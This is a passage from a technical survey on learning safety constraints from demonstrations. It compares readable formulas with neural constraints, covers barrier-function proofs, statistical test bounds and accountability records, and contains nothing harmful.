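Even so, agents trained under the formula collided less often and left the road less often than agents trained without a constraint, and they did better than agents trained with a hand-written reward that penalised both. There was no true constraint to compare the formula with, and an average over ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how the agents behave in jams. Someone who saw only these results might well have approved the formula, but anyone who reads it can see the lower limit on speed.

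### Evolving formulas about order and time

The tree's clauses describe a single moment, so they can't express a rule such as "wait until the light is green". Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn formulas in a version of linear temporal logic for runs of limited length. They search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from a population and recombines them. The search alternates with training a policy:

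1. Create many small formulas with blank thresholds, such as "always (speed < ?)" or "(distance > ?) until (force < ?)". For a state with ten numbers there are 860 of these basic formulas, from which the algorithm takes a sample.
2. Fill in the thresholds and score each formula by the share of earlier policies' runs that it rejects. A formula that rejects even one expert run scores zero, and long formulas lose points.
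3. Produce new formulas by swapping parts of the best ones, changing or removing parts, and inserting operators. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the best formula, and add its runs to those that the next formula should reject.
5. After several rounds from step 2, choose the formula whose policy acts most like the experts.

Step 2 makes no allowance for human error, so if one driver in a hundred runs a red light, the correct rule about red lights scores zero.

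The researchers tested the method on rules that they had written themselves, so it is possible to compare each learned formula with the true one. In the first navigation task, an agent moves among coloured regions. It must always avoid red, and must avoid blue until it has reached green. With each colour standing for the distance to the nearest region of that colour, the two formulas are:

```
True:     always (red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08)
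Learned:  (always (red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081
```

The thresholds are nearly identical, but the learned formula moves "always" inside the brackets before "until". This usually makes no difference, because if the agent takes at least one step to reach green, the bracketed part has to be true at the start, and "always" then applies to the rest of the run. But if the agent starts in green, "until" is satisfied immediately and the bracketed part never applies. The learned formula then lets the agent drive into red later, which the true formula forbids.

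A careful reader can also list every way the learned formula could allow a violation. The learned limits for red and blue are stricter than the true ones, so they can't cause a violation. Any run that obeys the learned formula and violates the true one must either start in green or involve a distance to green between 0.08 and 0.081. An auditor can't usually derive such a list from a network. But this reasoning is difficult, and people judged fewer than half of the cases correctly in Siu and colleagues' experiment on checking temporal logic.

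In the second navigation task, the agent has to visit red, green and blue in that order:

```
True:     eventually (red < 0.06 and eventually (green < 0.05
              and eventually (blue < 0.04)))
Learned:  (eventually (blue < 0.041) until green < 0.049) until red < 0.061
```

The learned formula usually requires nearly the right order, but it mentions the colours in reverse, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that blue comes first. At every step before the agent reaches red, a visit to green must still lie ahead, and until that visit, a visit to blue must lie ahead too. The formula again has a gap at the start, since an agent that begins in red has already satisfied it and needn't go anywhere.

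To test the formulas separately from the policies, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula for each task, generated 1,000 runs that obeyed it, and counted how many violated the true rule.

| Task | What the true rule requires | Runs violating it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% |
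| Wiping a surface | Press hard enough between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Putting a peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg touching the gripper and the hole at the right stages | 11.2% |

The trained agents did worse than these examples suggest. In the settings where they had learned the formulas, their highest average violation rate was 32.5%, in the first navigation task. In new settings, agents violated the rule for the peg task in 63.3% of runs. The policy training treats the formula as a soft constraint, and a run counts as a violation even if the agent breaks the rule slightly for a single step. The violations in the peg task were mostly small, but the contrast between 63.3% and 11.2% suggests that the agent's failure to follow the formula was a larger problem there than the formula itself.

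The five rival methods did much worse in the new settings, violating the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one method that often got stuck at the starting point in the wiping task. But three of the five learn constraints that depend only on the current state and action. Such a constraint doesn't track whether the agent has already visited green, so it can't forbid blue before that visit and allow it afterwards. Their failure shows that these tasks need memory. Cho and colleagues didn't test a neural constraint with memory, which might have done as well as the formulas.

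### Learned rules with exceptions

A third approach is inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for general rules that explain a set of examples. People supply the vocabulary, such as "on the road" or "at a junction". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) used it to learn social norms as short logic programs. The learned constraints were hard, meaning they could never be broken, which is a problem when a rule needs an exception.

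Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, turn the constraints into penalties and let a person intervene. Their system works in a loop:

1. Train an agent on the task and find an action that it favours but the experts never took.
2. Add this action to a list of suspected violations and search for a rule that covers the list.
3. Let a person reject the rule, supply an informative example, or suggest which concepts to use. This step is optional.
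4. Subtract a penalty from the reward for every action that the rule covers, with larger penalties for newer rules, and start again.

In a traffic simulation, the agent was supposed to stay on the road and enter junctions only on green. The system learned one rule against moves that lead off the road and another against entering a junction when the light is red. Both rules read almost like English, and a reader can see a possible gap in them, because the rule about red lights doesn't cover amber. Deane and Ray print only part of the learned program, so another rule may deal with amber.

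They then added a pothole that blocked the road, along with demonstrations of experts driving around it. Under a hard rule against leaving the road, the agent would be stuck. In their system it learned a new rule about the pothole and left the road to get past, accepting the smaller penalty for doing so. The new rule reads:

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), beforePothole(B,C,D), not(go(A,D))
```

In words, action A is invalid if the agent's position (B, C) is "before a pothole" with respect to direction D and A doesn't go in direction D. The rule requires a detour if D is the way round the pothole, but allows only driving into the pothole if D is the direction of the pothole. Deane and Ray clearly intend the first meaning, but an auditor could confirm this only by looking up the definition of "beforePothole".

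The exception appears nowhere in the text. The old rule still makes every move off the road invalid, and only the size of the penalties determines which rule prevails. Suppose each move off the road has a penalty of 5 and breaking the pothole rule has a penalty of 12. The agent will take a detour with two moves off the road (a total penalty of 10), but if the detour needs three (a total of 15), the agent will drive through the pothole instead. Penalties also depend on when the system learned a rule, not on how much the rule matters, so a minor courtesy learned last could outweigh the rule about red lights.

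Deane and Ray suggest that the person in step 3 could steer the system towards a version of the road rule that mentions potholes, so that the exception becomes part of the text. An auditor could then check the exception without knowing the penalties. They expect such help to speed up learning, but their three-page paper includes no measurements of learning speed, violation rates or how well people understood the rules.

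### Choices made before the learning starts

All three methods depend on features that somebody chose. Cho and colleagues gave every method features related to the true rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region, so the search started with relevant features. In the highway formula, the gap and the speed are separate features, and the tree compares only one feature at a time with a fixed number. It could approximate a two-second gap at speeds from 20 to 48 m/s with seven clauses, one for each band of 4 m/s, though each clause would be up to 8 metres too strict at the bottom of its band. A single clause would be enough if "gap in seconds" were a feature, but a person who thinks of adding that feature already knows most of the rule.

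A formula's vocabulary can also depend on a neural network. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, calls translating raw observations into concepts such as "in a restricted area" a critical bottleneck, and suggests that large models trained on images and text could do it. A rule that used such a concept would be readable, but an auditor would have to test the network that decides when the concept applies.

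Even with a good vocabulary, the demonstrations may not show whether a rule exists. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, give the example of a robot that has to visit two regions. If the shortest route passes through region 1 first, a demonstration of that route can't show whether the order was compulsory. A second demonstration, in which the expert takes a longer route to reach region 1 first, shows that it was. Their algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, under assumptions that include knowing how close to optimal the demonstrators were and how many basic conditions the formula can use. The shortest consistent formula may still leave out a rule the experts were following.

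Faults in the data also affect the thresholds. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens trained a network whose structure can be converted directly into a logical rule, and tested it on a simple navigation task with one forbidden region. They then replaced some of the expert runs with runs by agents that ignored the constraint. The table uses the same overlap score as Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, where 1 is a perfect match.

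| Runs that ignored the constraint | Region that the learned rule forbids | Overlap with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

The rule first expands to cover safe areas, then shrinks until it misses much of the hazard. Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20% of bad runs, which is a generous reading of an overlap of 0.67. All four rules are equally short and clear, so a reader who didn't know the true region would have no reason to trust the first more than the last.

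### Whether readability costs accuracy

The experiments don't settle whether a short formula is less accurate than a network with thousands of weights. On the simulated robots, Baert and colleagues' trees led to good policies and a neural constraint did not. However, the neural method was their own earlier one, and they attribute its failure to the tasks being much more complex than those it was developed on. In Cho and colleagues' tests, formulas beat neural constraints, but those constraints had no memory. The highway recordings favor the network, since Gaurav and colleagues' network captured a relation between speed and distance that the tree's formula lacks, but the two teams used different features and nobody knows the true constraint.

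Baert's dissertation compares the team's own methods and finds no clear winner. The logic programs are the most readable but work only in simple settings with a limited number of distinct states and a hand-made vocabulary. The trees handle more complex settings but overfit, because they treat anything unlike the demonstrations as forbidden. The neural method scales best but is less readable. Its policies obeyed the true constraints well, but the network itself did not represent them precisely.

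With deeper trees, Baert and colleagues got longer formulas that forbade more, which usually lowered the cost but could also lower the reward. They chose the best depth for each task by looking at the results. In practice, an auditor who asks for a shorter formula may get a more permissive one, and without a true constraint to compare it with, it is hard to tell whether the missing clauses were too restrictive or ruled out real hazards.

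A fair comparison would give a formula and a network the same demonstrations, features and memory, then count each one's missed hazards and over-restrictions. It would also ask people to find the faults in both. None of these experiments did either, so the claim that the formulas are easier to audit rests mainly on the fact that they are text. The first few clauses of the highway formula support that claim, since the 20.67 is easy to notice there. An auditor would probably do better to plot the clause with seven comparisons on four sensors than to read it, as with a network.

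## Proofs and statistical guarantees for learned constraints

Queries and plots check a constraint at chosen states, and a reader can lose track of a long formula. A proof can cover every state in a region at once, including those nobody thought to test, so an auditor might reasonably ask for one before approving a network that nobody can read. But a developer who calls a learned constraint "certified" could mean any of three things:

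1. The network has a stated property, such as giving a negative score to every state within a metre of an obstacle.
2. A controller that uses the network never leaves the set of states that the network marks as safe.
3. That set contains none of the real hazards.

### A correct proof and a missed hazard

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². A network gives each state the score

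$$B(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{16}$$

The score is the distance the car would have left after an emergency stop, and zero or more means "safe". It is easy to prove that no state beyond the wall, where the distance d to the wall is negative, gets a safe score. It is also easy to prove that a controller can keep the score from becoming negative, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as d.

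Suppose somebody parks a lorry 10 metres in front of the wall. The car can reach the lorry at 12 metres per second and still have a score of 10 − 144/16 = 1, so it can hit the lorry without leaving the set that the network marks as safe. Both proofs are still correct, but they are only about the wall.

Weak brakes could also cause a crash, but the assumed braking rate appears in the proof, so an auditor can test it on a track. An auditor can't discover the missing lorry by reading the proof.

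### Control barrier functions

Control engineers call a score like B a control barrier function if it meets two conditions, which Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state for a broad class of systems. Let S be the set of states that people have declared safe. Every state outside S must have a negative score. And in every state x with a score of zero or more, at least one available control u must satisfy

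$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0$$

Here Ḃ is the rate at which the score changes under that control, and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets the score fall, but only slowly when it is near zero, and not at all when it is zero. A standard theorem then guarantees that a suitable controller can keep the score non-negative forever.

For the car, Ḃ is −v + vu/8, where u is the braking rate. With α = 1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the inequality requires no braking at 45 metres from the wall, at least 4 m/s² at 35 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. Engineers can use the inequality to build a safety filter that changes an ordinary controller's action only as much as the inequality requires.

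Whether a score is a valid barrier depends on the system as well as the obstacle, as the BRT does. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a robot that can move in any direction or stop at once. For this robot, the distance to the edge of a round obstacle is a valid barrier. The same formula fails for a car that drives at a fixed speed of 1 and can only steer. If the car is just in front of the obstacle and facing it, its score falls at a rate of 1 however it steers, so no available control satisfies the inequality.

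### Proving the conditions for a network

A neural barrier can have thousands of weights, and the conditions must hold at infinitely many states. Vertovec and colleagues make this manageable by enclosing the network between simpler functions. Take a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs x between −1 and 3, its output always lies above 0 and below the straight line 0.75(x + 1). By combining such bounds layer by layer, a program gets an upper and a lower bound on the whole network. The full procedure works as follows:

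1. Divide the state space into small pieces, which are triangles if there are two dimensions.
2. On each piece, calculate bounds on the network's score, on its slope and on the equations of motion.
3. If even the most pessimistic combination of bounds meets the conditions, they hold for every state in the piece.
4. If even the most optimistic combination breaks them, the network isn't a valid barrier.
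5. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, so split the piece along its longest edge and try again.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, a solver that searches for a state that breaks the conditions. If dReal can rule out every such state, the conditions hold. The table gives their results on six test problems, each with a different network. They used a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. Their method proved the conditions in all six problems.

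| Units in each hidden layer | Time with their method | Pieces examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

When dReal finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster. These networks are large enough to be useful, but the systems are small. Several have only two state variables, and one of the larger ones, a cart balancing a pole, has four. The highway network from Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 76 inputs, and these results give no evidence that the method could handle that many.

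Other recent results are on a similar scale. In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), the solver Z3 took 5.4 seconds to check a neural-network barrier with two hidden layers of eight units for a flexible robot arm. Checking a polynomial barrier took 9.5 seconds with a different technique, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In another comparison, Z3 took 247 seconds and the sum-of-squares technique took 11, so neither is always faster.

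Failure to find a barrier is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) compares several sets of sufficient conditions for systems affected by chance. In one example with very small networks, one set of conditions produced no valid barrier in four attempts, while two others succeeded every time. Each attempt took between 47 and 206 seconds.

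Researchers are also looking for easier ways to produce barriers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains the network on whole sets of states. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes the certificate, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it. An auditor doesn't need to trust the language model, because a wrong certificate would fail the check.

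For a constraint learned through ICL, the main obstacle is specifying S, the set of safe states, rather than speed. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check takes S as an input, but people usually turn to ICL because they can't write S down. An auditor could use the set that the learned constraint allows as S. A successful proof would then show only that the controller never enters a state that the network forbids, and wouldn't reveal whether the network had missed the lorry.

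### A barrier learned through ICL

Yang and Sibai use ICL to supply the missing labels. They start with expert demonstrations, a model of the system's motion and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. One network learns to distinguish states the experts visited from states the current filtered controller visits. It then labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns a barrier from those labels. The two steps can alternate, but in most experiments the researchers trained the barrier only once, at the end, to save time.

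They also trained barriers on the same kind of simulated data with the correct labels. Comparing the two shows how much harm the learned labels do.

| System and number of state variables | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, 2 | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum, 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
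| Car at fixed speed, 3 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor, 6 | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the three smaller systems, the learned labels were nearly as good as the correct ones. On the quadrotor, the learned labels seem to account for most of the collisions. Retraining the barrier in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, compared with 66% and 75% for two earlier methods that learn barriers from demonstrations.

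None of these barriers comes with a proof. The training penalises a network for breaking the inequality at sampled states, while the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every state. This may explain why even the barriers trained on correct labels allowed some collisions. A verifier could search for states where the inequality fails, which might take only seconds for a system with two or three state variables. But it couldn't correct wrong labels, because a barrier that passed would be valid for the wrong set.

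The results also depend heavily on the threshold that turns the constraint network's output into labels. Yang and Sibai set it between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the system, and suggest choosing it with validation data. If engineers choose it by counting collisions, they have to know what counts as a collision. This is easy for a quadrotor above the ground but much harder for tailgating, which the paper gives as an example of a hard-to-specify failure.

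### States that must be unsafe

Some methods derive their guarantee from the demonstrations, so nobody has to state S. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume that how the system moves, the limits on its controls and the objective the experts optimize are all known. If an expert took the best safe route by that objective, every better route to the same goal must break the unknown constraint somewhere. An algorithm generates many of these better routes and uses them to infer where the violations must be.

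Suppose a route that scores better than the demonstrated one passes through squares A, B and C of a grid. If the demonstrations show that A and C are safe, B must be unsafe. If they show only that A is safe, at least one of B and C is unsafe, but the algorithm can't determine which. To apply this reasoning to a whole grid, a solver assumes that a given square is safe and looks for any set of unsafe squares that fits all the routes. If no such set exists, the square must be unsafe.

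In a test on a five-by-five grid, there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe squares. After four demonstrations, 256 were consistent with the experts' routes, and only three of those were also consistent with the more efficient routes being unsafe. No further task could have distinguished the three, because every more efficient route went through both or neither of the two squares in doubt.

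Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee covers only states in an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than the longest single step the system can take. A route that goes deeper must first land on an unsafe state nearer the edge, and that state is enough to explain why the route is forbidden. If the experts minimise distance, the method also learns little about long straight edges, because no shortcut passes through just one state beside them. In the experiments, the set of states guaranteed to be unsafe was usually much smaller than the true unsafe set.

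The method guards against over-restriction, but an agent that avoided only the states guaranteed to be unsafe could still drive into the middle of a hazard. Protecting against missed hazards requires the opposite guarantee, a set of states that are certainly safe.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, identify both certainly safe and certainly unsafe sets when the general shape of the constraint is known. Suppose the unsafe positions on a line form a single interval, and the data show that 4 and 6 are unsafe and 7 is safe. Then 5 must be unsafe, and everything beyond 7 must be safe, because an interval containing both 6 and a point beyond 7 would also contain 7. Assuming a shape makes the results much more useful, but they depend entirely on that assumption. If there is a second obstacle at 9, the method wrongly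 labels it as certainly safe.

The guarantee for the grid requires each square to be wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and the algorithm to check every square that a continuous route crosses. If the algorithm might skip some squares, the theorem guarantees only that the states learned as unsafe are within a certain distance of the unsafe region. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, that distance was as far as the car could travel in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest route. The car could cover the whole course in that time, so the guarantee excluded practically nothing. Because the drivers weren't perfect, the researchers treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it was at least 10% better than a driver's. The learned map was still roughly right in the experiment, but the theorem didn't guarantee that.

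### Mixtures of safe policies

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a guarantee about whole policies without needing to know what reward the demonstrators were pursuing. They describe each policy by its average totals of certain features, such as time spent speeding or number of crashes. They assume that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features and that every demonstrator stays within the limit on each cost.

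Suppose two demonstrators have policies π₁ and π₂, with feature totals f(π₁) and f(π₂), and a third policy's totals are a mixture of theirs, with a share λ from π₁. If w holds the unknown weights and κ is the unknown budget, the cost of the mixture is

$$J_C(\text{mix})=w\cdot\big(\lambda f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)f(\pi_2)\big)=\lambda J_C(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_C(\pi_2)$$

$$\le\lambda\kappa+(1-\lambda)\kappa=\kappa$$

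The mixture is therefore within budget, even though nobody knows w or κ. The same argument works for any number of demonstrators and constraints, so every policy whose totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because any policy outside this one breaks some constraint that fits all the demonstrations.

The argument doesn't extend to a union of boxes, such as the region that Baert and colleagues' decision tree allows, because the proof assumes that cost is a weighted sum of the features. That region contains (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) but not their midpoint. If the features are the two coordinates, a robot that stands at the midpoint has the same feature averages as one that tosses a coin to choose between the two allowed points. Any weighted sum of the coordinates therefore gives both robots the same average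 cost, so it can't forbid the midpoint while allowing both of the other points.

If one feature counts the time spent outside the boxes, the cost is again a weighted sum of the features and the theorem holds. The coin-tossing robot is safe, as it should be. The robot at the midpoint is still unsafe, but it no longer counts as a mixture of safe policies.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road junction. They learned the constraint from left and right turns and then used it for driving straight on. Every policy the software found inside the guaranteed set was safe. Sometimes it found none, particularly with few demonstrations, and the car then waited at the junction. With about 200 demonstrations, the policies also earned high rewards. Methods that inferred a reward instead of a constraint mostly avoided crashes but ignored limits on speed and distance that conflicted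 with the task.

They also prove that inferring a reward can't always be safe. Suppose the budget allows a risky shortcut on half of all runs, so the best permitted policy chooses between the two routes at random, with equal odds. Without a budget, choosing at random can be optimal only if both routes earn the same reward. But then taking the shortcut every time is also optimal, and that breaks the budget.

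The guarantee covers only average cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget. The features at the junction included indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so people had already named the worst hazards. The proof also uses each demonstrator's exact averages, but in practice these are estimated from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are enough. With ten features, three constraints, 100 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, about 43,500 runs from each demonstrator are enough to be 95% sure of exceeding no budget by more than 0.1, where the largest possible total cost is 10. For an excess of up to 0.5, about 1,740 runs are enough.

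### Confidence levels and better questions

The algorithm in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each run, a network estimates what share of people would judge it safe and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then uses a value from the low end of the range. If the average estimate is 0.9, for example, the value that the true share exceeds with 90% probability could be 0.77 with a little evidence and 0.86 with ten times as much. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint, and a user can see whether there are enough for the agent to do its job.

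In their tests, higher confidence led to fewer violations and lower rewards. At a confidence level of 70%, agents broke the true constraint in fewer than 30% of runs on four of five simulated robot tasks. Subramanian and colleagues treat this as agreement with the chosen level, but the level is the probability that a learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, which the violation rate doesn't measure. Learned constraints that were always slightly too lax would pass the same check if agents broke the true constraint in only 20% of runs. A direct test would be to learn many constraints from separate sets of demonstrations and count how many were strict enough.

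The levels that worked best, 70% to 80%, are also low for a safety guarantee. The direction of such a guarantee is easy to confuse. In a driving example, the researchers describe a learned gap d that is no larger than the true minimum safe gap 90% of the time. For the learned constraint to be at least as strict as the true one, d would have to be at least as large as the true gap.

Choosing better demonstrations is another way to reduce uncertainty. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its uncertainty at every point. It learns from places where an expert's route touches the edge of the forbidden region. It then finds the point on the estimated edge where the estimate is least certain, and picks a start and a goal for the next demonstration so that the shortest safe route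 should touch that point.

For a simulated quadcopter, the resulting constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the start and goal points were random. The researchers give no such figures for a robot arm with seven joints, because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample adequately. The estimates of remaining uncertainty are also only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how smoothly the constraint varies. The algorithm may sometimes propose a starting point with an estimated 30% chance of being safe, so someone using it outside a simulator would need to check its proposals first.

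### What 300 safe recordings can establish

Test data can support a guarantee even if nobody understands the network. Suppose an auditor collects 300 safe trajectories, independent of each other and of the training data, and the constraint flags none of them. If the constraint flagged 1% of safe trajectories in general, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The exact limit comes from

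$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0099$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate, the share of safe trajectories that the constraint flags, is below about 1%. For other sample sizes n with no false alarms, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper bound.

The trajectories must be independent. Three hundred clips of one commuter on one road are closer to one observation than to 300. Recordings made in summer also don't give a bound for winter. The auditor must also test a finished network. If a company tests ten networks that each flag 1% of safe trajectories, using 300 fresh trajectories for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one network flags none.

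Even a perfect result gives no information about missed hazards, because safe trajectories contain none. A constraint that allowed everything would pass.

To bound the rate of missed hazards, the auditor needs unsafe cases whose labels don't come from the network. These cases could come from simulated crashes, staged tests with dummies, or records of accidents and near misses. The high-reward runs that Zhang and colleagues generate could also be used, once a simulator or a person has confirmed that they are unsafe. If the constraint flags all of 300 independent unsafe cases, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it misses two of them, the upper limit rises to about 2.1%.

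This bound applies only to the kinds of hazard in the sample. If the simulator has no black ice, the auditor learns nothing about black ice. The alternative is to run the finished agent under supervision and count harmful events, whatever their cause. That could reveal hazards nobody had listed, but 300 harmless runs would show only that fewer than about 1% of runs are harmful. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless runs.

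### The same proofs for a written rule

All of these tools also work on written rules, often more easily. For the rule about the robot among hazards, a solver could prove that the code returns a cost of 1 whenever the robot's centre is within 0.2 of a hazard and a cost of 0 everywhere else. The rule also defines S, the set of positions outside those circles. Given a model of the robot's motion, engineers could then look for a barrier function and prove that a filtered controller never incurs a cost.

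A solver cannot determine whether a distance of 0.2 is far enough or whether the vase should have been on the list. A proof does not show that a rule, written or learned, matches what people wanted.

Lindner and colleagues' theorem connects the learned set to the constraint that the demonstrators obeyed, even if they never put it into words. This is one advantage of demonstrations over written rules, since a proof about a written rule starts from the text and doesn't connect it to what its author wanted but left unstated. But the theorem depends on assumptions about the demonstrators and the features, which an auditor has to check without a proof.

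A written S is at least easy to question and change. In Vertovec and colleagues' cart-pole problem, S requires the cart to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. It sets no limit on the pole's angle beyond the 30 degrees either way that the model covers. That is fine for a benchmark, but someone who wanted the pole kept nearly upright would have to add a limit, probably train a new barrier, and rerun the check.

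## Responsibility, records and repair

Leaving out a limit on the angle of a simulated pole does no harm. If a factory robot injured somebody because of a similar omission, people would want to know who had approved the constraint, why they had thought it good enough and how they were going to fix it. A person would have to answer those questions, though a proof about the robot's controller could help.

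### Someone to answer and someone to ask

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but the definition also fits a robot manufacturer and its regulator.

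Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because an actor that risks nothing is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone but are still effective.

By this definition, publishing a safety rule doesn't make a company accountable. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information, but nobody in particular has to examine what a company publishes. A company that posts its cost function online and ignores all letters about it is less accountable than one that has to defend an unreadable network before a regulator with the power to stop sales.

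"Accountable" is also used as praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in officials or organisations, from accountability as a mechanism for calling them to account. People who call written rules more accountable than networks are praising the text, but neither a text nor a network can face consequences. The form of a constraint matters because it affects how well the people responsible for it can explain it and how easily a forum can check their explanation.

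Most accountability work happens after something has gone wrong. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who says this work includes establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and judging both the conduct and the reasons given for it. After a crash, a forum would need to find out which constraint the vehicle was running, whether that constraint contributed to the crash, and what the people who approved it knew.

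### Who decided on a learned prohibition

The formula that Baert and colleagues learned from German highways forbids driving slower than 20.67 metres per second. The recorded drivers didn't decide that anyone should be forbidden to drive slower. They just happened to be driving faster. The researchers didn't choose the number either, and nor did any lawmaker. Someone could therefore argue that a learned constraint has no author:

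1. People have to answer for a prohibition only if they decided that it should apply.
2. The demonstrators decided how to drive, not what a machine should be forbidden to do.
3. The engineers chose the recordings and the algorithm, but they never decided on this prohibition.
4. Therefore, nobody has to answer for it.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because recordings don't separate rules from habits. People who follow a rule usually criticise others for breaking it, but hardly anyone minds when someone drops a habit, and a file of positions and speeds contains no criticism. The algorithm can therefore learn a shared habit as a prohibition, as probably happened with the lower speed limit, or a shared bad habit as a permission. If most of the recorded drivers leave a one-second gap, the network will tend to allow it, even if those drivers would recommend two seconds to a learner.

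The argument's first premise is wrong, because people often have to answer for things they didn't decide in detail. A restaurant has to answer for a bad oyster, even though it chose only the supplier. Under Bovens's definition, an actor has to justify its conduct, which here includes assuming a nominal reward, using recordings with little or no driving in traffic jams, setting a threshold and approving the learned constraint. A company that does these things has adopted the constraint, including the parts that nobody there noticed.

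European law also recognises goals that nobody wrote down. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), an AI system can have implicit objectives. These may arise from the training data, and people deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions.

A company that adopts a learned limit has to answer for it, but its answer may still be poor. If a forum asked why the limit was 20.67, the company could say that the recordings contained little slower driving, which explains the number but doesn't justify it. The author of a written rule might do no better, since whoever set the hazard distance to 0.2 may have copied it from older code. But an author who had a reason can give it. Nobody had a reason for the learned limit, so the company would have to find one afterwards or withdraw the limit.

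Approval also means less if the person who signs can't find out what they are approving. Someone who approves a network with 76 inputs may know little more than its test scores. Holding the company to account for deciding that the tests were enough is much fairer than blaming an employee who received a network, a test report and a deadline.

### What to write down before an accident

A company can explain an old decision only if it kept records. *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for the documents the EU's AI Act requires, describes documentation as a record of decisions over a system's life, including its purpose, design choices and development steps. These records need different entries for a written rule than for a constraint learned by a neural network.

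| Question after an accident | Written rule | Neural constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the limit come from? | Author, date and reason | Who the demonstrators were, what instructions they had, and which recordings the team left out |
| What did the team assume? | The machine and the situations that the author had in mind | The nominal reward and the dynamics of the demonstrators' machines |
| What else determines its effect? | Budget, time step and discount factor | The same, plus the threshold that turns scores into verdicts |
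| Which version was running? | Version of the text and of the code | The weights, with the training code, settings and random seed |

Faults in the training data may not be visible in the finished constraint. Baert and colleagues learned some rules partly from runs that ignored the constraint, and those rules looked as tidy as the more accurate one. A reader could have detected the problem only from a record of the runs.

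A team should keep the network's weights as well as the training recipe, because retraining with another seed gives a different network. An investigator who had only the recipe could end up examining a constraint that was never in the vehicle.

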